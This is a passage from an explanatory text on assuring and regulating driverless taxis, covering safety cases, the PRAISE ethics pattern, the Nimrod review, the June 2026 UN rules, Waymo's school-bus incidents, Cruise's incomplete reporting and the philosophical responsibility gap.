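Some engineers count defeaters instead. If they have resolved three out of five, they write 3|5. This count is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of safety, because the two that remain may be the serious ones, and a team can improve its score by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence. With the seven claims, for example, the regulator could not tell from a figure of 65% whether the weak point was the brakes or the cameras.

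### Bringing ethics into the argument

An assurance case that covers only injuries leaves out much of what people may object to in a taxi service. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, present a template called PRAISE and illustrate it with an imaginary robotaxi service. The template's main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, by which they mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Whether anyone protests doesn't settle this, because people can object without a good reason or stay silent when they have one.

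| Part of the argument | What the company has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Each group that is supposed to gain really does, and continues to | Measured air quality for residents |
| Harm | It has managed the hazards to each group, including stress, loss of privacy and loss of income | Limits on who can see street video |
| Human autonomy | The service does not manipulate or deceive people, and they can refuse it or stop it where appropriate | A passenger alone at night need not share with a drunken stag party |
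| Justice | The benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | No group gets only the risk |
| Transparency | People can find out how the machine works and how its makers reached their decisions | Published reasons for a choice of route |

The arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy each produce a table of effects on every group. In the justice argument, the company puts these tables together and looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive compensation. The company also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by raising the cost of travel for poorer residents.

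Finally, specialists and the people affected try to agree on what remains. They go back and forth between general principles, practical facts and their judgements about particular cases, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. To keep the most powerful party from dominating, participants can imagine that they do not know which group they belong to.

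Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's objection that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They reply that PRAISE defines its terms and gives trade-offs a definite place in the argument. That is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness. But the principles remain toothless wherever no regulator requires such an assurance case, because a company can decline to write one.

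The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines PRAISE with York's other methods. PRAISE supplies the ethical argument, SACE covers the whole machine, AMLAS covers components trained for one purpose, and a further part covers general-purpose models. If such a model interprets a passenger's request to "let me out here", the company would include evidence of how often people can trick the model, and link that evidence to a hazard such as stopping in a cycle lane. Habli and colleagues criticise work on the most advanced AI models for concentrating on what a model can do without considering where people will use it.

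### When everyone gains except one district

Suppose the taxis charge overnight at a depot outside the service area. To reach it, they drive empty through a district where nobody can order one. The company estimates the change in injuries per year, compared with the city's present traffic:

| Plan | Riders | Others in the service area | Depot district | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the district | 6 fewer | 5 fewer | 1 more | 10 fewer |
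| Take a longer route around it | 6 fewer | 3 fewer | No change | 9 fewer |
| Offer the service there too | 6 fewer | 4 fewer | 0.5 more | 9.5 fewer |

The original plan prevents the most injuries, but PRAISE rules it out because the depot district gets extra risk and nothing in return. The longer route removes that risk but adds one injury a year overall, because the empty taxis spend more time on other streets. Offering the service adds half an injury and gives the district something in return. The residents should see these figures before anyone chooses, because a pensioner who needs lifts to hospital may value the service much more than a parent whose children walk to school.

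The result also depends on how the company defines the groups. If it combined the depot district with everyone else outside the taxis, the table would show four fewer injuries for the combined group under the original plan, and the problem would no longer be visible. People outside the company should therefore have a say in defining the groups as well as in the final choice.

*Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) works through a larger hypothetical case. A city wants to replace 50 diesel buses, which provide 250,000 passenger-kilometres a day, with autonomous electric vehicles. The options are 500 small cars, 250 small cars with 25 buses, or 175 shared shuttles each carrying up to eight people.

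The shuttles rank first for safety. Their daily carbon footprint is 11,500 kg, almost the same as the small cars' and about half the mixed fleet's. But the bus drivers lose their jobs, people travelling alone have to share, and disabled people have less freedom to travel when and where they want. McDermid and colleagues suggest retraining the drivers, letting disabled permit holders keep driving into the centre, and adding some small cars for people who want to travel alone.

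They assigned most of the scores themselves, without asking passengers or drivers. The example shows how to lay out a trade-off, but a real city would still have to find out whether a bus driver considers retraining a fair exchange.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had completed for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier.

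*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, found that the safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork supporting a conclusion already reached.

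A safety case starts with the claim that the machine is safe, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A taxi company with a good crash record could easily treat a hazard as unlikely because it has not yet hurt anyone. The search for defeaters is meant to counter this bias, but it needs people who would be pleased to find a serious one. Engineers facing a launch date may not welcome one, so the company should give the job to a separate team with the authority to delay the launch.

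### What studies of assurance cases have found

Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work. Industries adopted them because the idea seemed sensible. A good test would compare accident rates under safety cases with rates under detailed rules, but industries usually change many things at once after a disaster, which makes the effect of the safety case hard to isolate.

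Most studies of how people use assurance cases are small. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They relied mainly on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and distrusted numerical scores. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that no more than two of the practitioners in one such study named Assurance 2.0. The paper's researchers used the method anyway because they expected it to help compare cases, even if it could not produce a reliable probability that a claim is true.

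Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently. They used these papers to draw up 16 criteria for a good record, including who raised the doubt, which version of the system it applies to, why it matters and what risk remains after the repair. They turned the criteria into a standard card and tried it on two systems. An engineer who later read a card for the wet-road defeater would learn why the taxi slows to 20 km/h in rain, and would be less likely to remove the rule to save time. The researchers have not yet tested the cards with users, so nobody knows whether they help teams catch more errors.

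AI systems make assurance cases harder to keep up to date. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, so a case may need new claims later. Companies also often argue that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. That argument is weak if nobody certified the old system either. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for such arguments and apply them to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. This one example shows that the templates are usable, but not that they make systems safer.

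Despite this thin evidence, safety cases are spreading. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies. Safety cases are also central to the new international rules for driverless vehicles.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The rules that UN regulators adopted on 24 June 2026 require five main things of a manufacturer:

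- a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits;
- a safety case showing that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk;
- credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- monitoring of vehicles in service, with reports to the authorities;
- a recorder that stores safety data and protects it from tampering.

The authorities can judge whether a test environment is suitable, and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. A company that relied on the taxi simulator described earlier would therefore have to explain why the simulator got the wet stopping distance wrong.

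The rules describe good driving in words and set no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. Sidley quotes a requirement from the draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, a standard close to the one in Britain's draft principles. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an official explains that the drafts depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

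This makes sense for crash rates, which nobody can measure well before launch. But it gives each authority wide discretion, so two could reach different conclusions about the same wet-road argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises draft guidance from May 2026 that should help, because it explains how to structure a safety case and choose confirmatory tests. The guidance also includes numerical thresholds for which events a company must report, although regulators set none for approving the vehicle.

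### Legal effect and start date

The rules come in two sets because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members can recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, with much the same content, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. This second regulation does not change any country's law by itself. Each government decides how much of it to adopt and may set stricter rules. China's representative told the working group in January that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

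The UN Regulation will probably take effect around 30 January 2027, although some sources give an earlier date. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation then becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members have done so. UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, and ERTICO, a European public-private transport partnership, gave late July 2026. The legal notice is the better source, so companies should not assume that the regulation is already in force. When it does take effect, it will not bind a member that has objected or has said that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

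### Approval before sale and self-certification

In the EU, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. EU law adopts UN regulations made under the 1958 agreement either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective. A requirement to show "no unreasonable risk" is not specific or objective, so Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. In March 2026 the US had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, although a bill in Congress would require more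 of manufacturers and replace many state rules. States such as California decide whether a driverless service may operate on their roads.

Under the European system, an outsider could find the missing seventh claim before anyone rides in the taxi. But the authority needs enough skilled staff to challenge a large technical argument, or its approval may mean little more than QinetiQ's signature did. Self-certification gets vehicles onto the road sooner, but an outside reviewer may see the argument only after a crash.

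Other machines fall somewhere between these systems:

| Machine | Who judges it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drones on higher-risk flights in the EU | The national aviation authority, before the flights begin | The operator's risk assessment |
| Autonomous cargo ships | The country where the ship is registered | National rules, with international rules still developing |
| Industrial machinery in the EU | Usually the manufacturer | Its own risk assessment and technical file |

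The usual risk assessment for drones sets a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Operators estimate the risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and do not have to prove it by flying. For ships, the International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one for 2032. EU machinery rules that apply from January 2027 require an outside body to assess certain machines, including those in which a self-learning component performs a safety function. A warehouse robot might therefore need outside approval for a learned system that detects people, but not for a fixed barrier that protects them.

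### Is the public road a laboratory?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's 2022 regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how autonomous vehicles will behave. Regulators restrict where a vehicle can drive, test its overall behaviour in chosen scenarios, and then rely on road testing and monitoring after approval. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and putting it into service, and makes members of the public subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

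The rules themselves contain the regulators' best answer to Eriksson's article, which appeared only on 17 November. The UN framework requires a safety case and credible tests before approval, then monitoring to find out whether the case was right. No amount of testing before launch could have shown whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, so a regulator who insisted on knowing this first would never approve a driverless car. Regulators also accept uncertainty about human drivers, who may pass a short test and still turn out to be dangerous.

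That answer justifies some uncertainty, but it does not address consent. Unlike the taxi's passenger, the child behind the van has no choice about the risk. Porter and colleagues suggest that trusted regulators may consent on behalf of people who cannot practically be asked. If so, the regulator should be able to show those people what it accepted for them, including the defeaters that the company left unresolved. A company can meet the UN requirement to make its case to the authorities without making it to the parents at the school.

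Regulators can also limit the experiment by approving a service in stages, for example 20 taxis before 300, with the school street last. Eriksson is right that approval now comes before the evidence is complete, and starting small would expose fewer people if the safety case is wrong.

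## Watching the machine in service and investigating failures

A safety case is partly a forecast, and the company can start checking it on the day the taxis begin carrying passengers. The UN rules require manufacturers to check it. The hard part is finding a wrong claim before someone gets hurt.

### Warning signs that come before injuries

Waymo drives enough miles to detect a bad update from injury crashes within weeks, but a small fleet does not. At Waymo's rate, the 300 taxis in our example city would have about 11 injury crashes a year, so the company might need months to tell a doubled rate from chance. It therefore has to count events that happen more often than injury crashes.

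| Warning sign | Count it per | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, such as passing a stopped school bus | 1,000 stopped buses met | A taxi that fails to recognise a bus logs no violation |
| Near misses, such as coming within a second of a collision | 1,000 km | Other drivers cause many of them |
| Exits from the ODD | 100 hours of service | The sensor that missed the limit may also miss the exit |
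| Calls for remote assistance | 1,000 km, by type of question | A fall may mean that the software has become overconfident |

The second column matters because a raw count of bus violations falls to zero in the school holidays, whatever the software does. The company also needs records that do not come from the taxi, such as complaints, police reports and footage from other people's cameras.

### Setting thresholds and restricting the fleet

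Suppose the taxis move off too early at stopped buses twice a month on average. If the company investigates whenever the monthly count reaches five, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 5% of months. With 20 indicators like this one, the company would get about one false alarm a month. Raising the threshold to seven cuts this to about one a year. But if the true rate triples to six a month, there is a 61% chance that the first month's count will stay below seven.

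Two thresholds work better than one. At five events, an engineer watches the recordings. At seven, the company restricts the service unless it has already found a harmless cause. The threshold should be one for events in which only luck prevented a serious injury, such as a taxi driving past a school bus's stop arm while a child is in the road.

The restriction should depend on what the company knows about the fault. If the fault appears only at certain times or places, the taxis can avoid them. If it began with an update, the company may be able to reinstall the previous version. If nobody knows the cause and the next event could kill someone, the company should take the fleet out of service. Even then, taxis should normally finish their trips and return to the depot instead of stopping in the road.

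### The school buses of Atlanta and Austin

Every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median, as Education Week (2026) explains. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and children may cross in front of it.

Waymo described the software fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its cars had a long-standing feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was obstructing the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

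On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. The same day in Atlanta, a car stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had very probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

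On 30 October, Waymo decided on an urgent fix, which it installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted more violations using cameras on its buses. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology.

On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had recorded five violations since a letter from Waymo on 5 November, and that Waymo "disagreed" with the demand. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents and asked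 whether Waymo had stopped operating during the hours the district specified and whether it planned a recall.

By 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that this citation came after the fix. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Every car already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing on the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses and that it would not suspend service.

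A school-hours restriction would have been the better choice until there was good evidence that the fix worked. The drawback is that some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. A narrower rule, such as keeping the taxis off bus routes at those times, would have affected fewer passengers.

### The wrong answer from a remote agent

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus picking up students, according to the NTSB's preliminary record. Three other vehicles drove past. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another vehicle followed it.

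The August fault made cars move off by themselves, but this car had stopped and asked for help. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented the agent's wrong answer. The same violation can have several causes, so a company should track the violation itself. A wrong "no" here could have endangered a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have delayed an empty car briefly. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus.

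The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Waymo school bus incidents. It opened its investigation on 23 January, by which time Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine, according to Education Week. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

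### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed, but the query could lead to another recall.

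Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Neither federal agency had announced a cause by mid-November.

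NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. Waymo's claim would then be good evidence of improvement. Waymo received its 12 citations in 51 days, and at that rate it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 140 days of school term between April and early November. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, so the absence of citations does not prove that the violations stopped.

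### A low crash rate and a persistent fault

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The fault is consistent with that figure. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 50 school buses in a year, and one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. The expected number of injuries is 0.05, too small to show up among the fleet's other injury crashes, so the crash rate can look excellent while the fleet keeps making the same dangerous error.

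Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States, and School Bus Fleet reports that people were driving in the vast majority of the thousands of cases in Austin. Waymo may be right that its cars do better than human drivers, but a fair comparison needs the number of illegal passes per stopped bus, which the recall report does not give for either group.

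Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers helps a city decide whether the taxis are worth having. But even a favourable comparison would not excuse a known fault, because a company can correct every car at once, or keep them all away from school buses, which nobody can do with human drivers.

Waymo's cars had other specific weaknesses besides the school-bus fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (June 2026) concerns driving at speed through freeway construction zones. California's freeway ban followed five months later.

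### What an update does to old evidence

The August release shows how an update can break something that used to work. Engineers check for this with regression tests, which repeat old tests on new software. They should add a test for every past failure and keep it permanently. Each test should reproduce the failure in detail. Many of Waymo's cars stopped for the bus at first, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the failure.

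The company can also run the new version on recordings of every stopped bus its fleet has encountered, and look for cases where the old version waited and the new one would move off. Engineers then trace which claims in the safety case depend on the changed part, which for a change to prediction is nearly all of them.

In a staged release, a few cars receive the update first. This catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of Waymo's fleet had tried the August software, those cars would have received about one citation every 85 days at the rate above. A two-week trial would have had an 85% chance of producing none. The company should therefore look for smaller signs of trouble during the trial, such as a car that creeps forward while the stop arm is out.

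Machines also change without an update, as parts wear and surroundings alter. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a machine should check whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. It would carry two models:

- A **safety model**, taken from the safety case, sets out the assumptions and limits that the machine must respect.
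- A **self model** describes its parts and how each should behave.

If a sensor that is supposed to report 20 times a second drops to ten, the machine can detect the difference, stop relying on that sensor and tell its operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to catch. When the machine detects that it may be leaving its certified limits, it tries to keep the problem from getting worse. It does not certify itself again, so the term "self-certification" is a little misleading.

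This would work for worn brakes or a misaligned camera. It would probably not have caught the school-bus fault, because every part was working and the designers had not foreseen the interaction. It would help if the safety model also listed the software versions that the evidence covers, so that a taxi with any other version would refuse passengers.

### What an investigator needs

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out what it did and why. For the taxi, the recorder should store:

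- the software version and the condition of the sensors and brakes;
- the objects that the taxi detected and how it classified them;
- each decision, with the reasons if the software produces any;
- every action by the runtime monitor;
- every message to and from remote staff.

All of these need timestamps from the same clock. In the Austin case, a recorder without the office messages would have shown only that the car stopped, waited and then passed the bus, and investigators might have blamed the driving software. Because many learned drivers give no readable reasons for their actions, the recorder should keep their exact inputs so that investigators can replay the scene with the same software version.

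A taxi produces too much data to keep it all. It could store full detail for a few minutes and save it permanently after a collision or hard braking. But passing a school bus involves neither, so the taxi also needs a compact log of its decisions that it keeps for weeks.

A recording is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. On the users' scale, a manual is near the bottom. At level 3 a user can ask why the machine has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Higher levels on the investigators' scale require fuller records of the machine's decisions and the reasons for them. Because the scales are separate, a taxi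 company could not use a friendly explanation on the passenger's screen to hide a poor recorder.

RoboTIPS, a British research project led by Jirotka and Winfield, staged robot accidents to work out how to investigate real ones. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed while her care robot wanders nearby. The robot should have called for help but apparently did not. Volunteers played the witnesses, and investigators combined their accounts with the robot's recorded data.

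When the project moved some of this work online, participants played a witness in an interview and explained what they would do and what they thought had happened. The researchers found this efficient and useful, with little risk of distressing anyone. This finding is mainly about the interview method. A stronger test of the recorder would give one team of investigators access to its data and another team access only to the witnesses, then compare how often each team found the planted cause.

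### What Cruise left out

Good records achieve little if the company withholds them. The day after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's staff met federal and state officials. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, but nobody mentioned it in the meetings. The staff relied on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The firm blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff intended to mislead the regulators.

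Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the crash was not the only reason for the company's end.

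Cruise could correct the pull-over software with a recall, but its credibility was harder to repair. An official who discovers one serious omission has to doubt the company's other figures too, even the good ones. A company can protect itself by sending regulators the complete recording and a plain written description of the worst thing in it, such as "the car dragged the pedestrian", so that staff do not rely on the video to disclose it.

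### How much to tell the public

Regulators need more access to service records than the public does. The reasons for protecting some test data also apply to these records, and footage from a school bus shows where children live. Companies may also record fewer near misses if each one is reported in the news.

Aviation has a partial answer to the last problem. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme in which American pilots and other staff report their own mistakes, with some protection from penalties. NASA removes the names and makes the reports available for others to learn from. A similar scheme would make it easier for a taxi company's remote agents to admit a wrong answer like the one in Austin. The protection is for the person who reports, though, and gives a company no reason to hide how often its cars break a rule.

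Bot Mutiny points out that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents in the school-bus query confidential. The public therefore knows that most happened after the fix, but not whether that means six incidents or 60. Publishing the total would not identify any child. Waymo could fairly object that the total alone would be misleading while its fleet is growing, but it could address this by also publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met. Parents in Austin learned as much as they did because the school district owned the cameras. Passengers alone in a taxi, or a crew waiting for a drone outside a mine, usually have no such independent record.

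## Settling who answers for harm

A good record can show that a driverless taxi passed a school bus because a remote agent gave it the wrong answer, but people still have to decide who is responsible. When a person drives, that person is usually the first to be blamed and asked to pay. A driverless taxi has no driver, and some philosophers argue that for certain harms nobody else can fairly be held responsible.

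### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people treat ordinary machines:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. A manual normally passes control from the maker to the user, because it tells the user what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house, we blame whoever was using it. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.
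3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and no manual can tell the user.
4. Nobody can supervise such a machine in real time if it reacts too fast or has information that people lack.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to answer for them fairly.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias thinks people will not give up such machines, so he wants moral practice and the law to adapt.

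Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches the harsher conclusion that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict. Blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses for itself, and punishing the machine achieves nothing because it cannot suffer.

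Neither argument fits a taxi very well. A taxi company normally trains a version of its software, tests it and leaves it unchanged until the next update, so the taxi will not learn new behaviour on the road. The company can't predict every decision, but it can estimate how often the taxi will make a bad one. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out any particular error. That standard is too strict, since a drug company also knows only how often its product harms people, and we still expect it to answer for selling the drug. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A taxi takes its destination from a passenger and its limits from its makers, so it is much closer to the artillery than to his imagined aircraft.

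### Four replies

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that losing control does not free people from responsibility. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the wheel, but knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, whoever puts a self-driving car on the road knows that it might hit a cyclist, though not when or where. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

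It is less convincing when it treats the car's occupant as the most obvious culprit. A taxi passenger knows almost nothing about the software and has no say in its release, so the same reasoning points to the company. The comparison also weakens if the taxis are safer than the drivers they replace, because the company may then be making the road safer, whereas the driver with epilepsy makes it more dangerous. We might then find nothing to blame the company for and still expect it to answer to the injured cyclist.

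In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents again. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they are blameless.

A driverless crash may involve many such people. In one of Kiener's cases, an engineer's software speeds the car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear conditions, and the car's owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, but both people must answer for it, although whoever contributed more may have the stronger duty. On this view, the difficulty is that too many people are responsible, not that nobody is. This only partly answers Matthias,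 who asks whom we can fairly blame. It also leaves many people waiting for one another to answer, so somebody has to decide who goes first.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance. A president or general would sign a "blank check" for the machines' actions and accept punishment for any wrong they did. The person must hold a high office, understand the risk and agree freely. If nobody will sign, the machines should not be deployed. A driverless taxi company could ask the same of its chief executive. This gives the signatory a strong reason to ask hard questions before launch. The proposal is weaker as a theory of blame, because signing a form does not make a careful executive guilty of a freak accident.

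Other philosophers deny that the problem is new. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace it to an older dispute about whether people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control, or because of how we hold one another responsible. Those who see a gap tend to hold the first view. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether the gap exists, but *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the idea that technology creates one. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in accountability results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices.

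The argument from deployment seems the strongest for a taxi service. It leaves only a narrow gap in responsibility, for harm of a kind that careful people could not have foreseen. Human activity also causes such accidents, and Matthias himself notes that society then shares the cost. The more practical danger is that a company with nobody to blame will also fail to explain the harm, pay for it or fix its cause.

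### Four duties that different people can hold

| Duty | What creates it | Who might hold it after a taxi crash |
|---|---|---|
| Accept blame | Wrongdoing | A manager who released software that had failed a test |
| Explain | A part in causing harm that one had a duty to prevent | The developer, the operator and remote staff |
| Compensate | A law or contract that assigns the cost, with or without fault | An insurer |
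| Repair | The power to stop it happening again | The developer for software, the council for the road |

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. An insurer can pay for a crash it had no part in, and an engineer can correct a colleague's mistake, without either being morally to blame.

Because the duties are separate, a company can also fulfil one and neglect the others. A confidential settlement may compensate a family without telling them what happened. The Cambridge chapter argues that it might not matter much if no one can be blamed, provided engineers can prevent the harm from happening again, but if they fix the fault quietly, the family still has no explanation.

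### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, however, the human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly raised the nose until the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning restarted. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them,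 but American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes but objects to explanations that stop there. Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, although investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of work. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their coverage in the American media, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

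The safety driver in the Tempe crash partly fits the pattern. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of that blame was fair, but nobody who decided how Uber designed and staffed its test cars faced charges.

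A remote assistant is even easier to blame. In the Austin school-bus case, the log contains one wrong word from one identifiable agent. Before blaming the agent, the company should find out whether another trained agent would have made the same mistake. It could send the same question and images to 20 agents, mixed in with their ordinary work and with the same time to answer. If six of them also get it wrong, the fault is probably in the question or the images. If none does, the agent's own error matters more, although the company still chose to rely on a single answer.

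### British law

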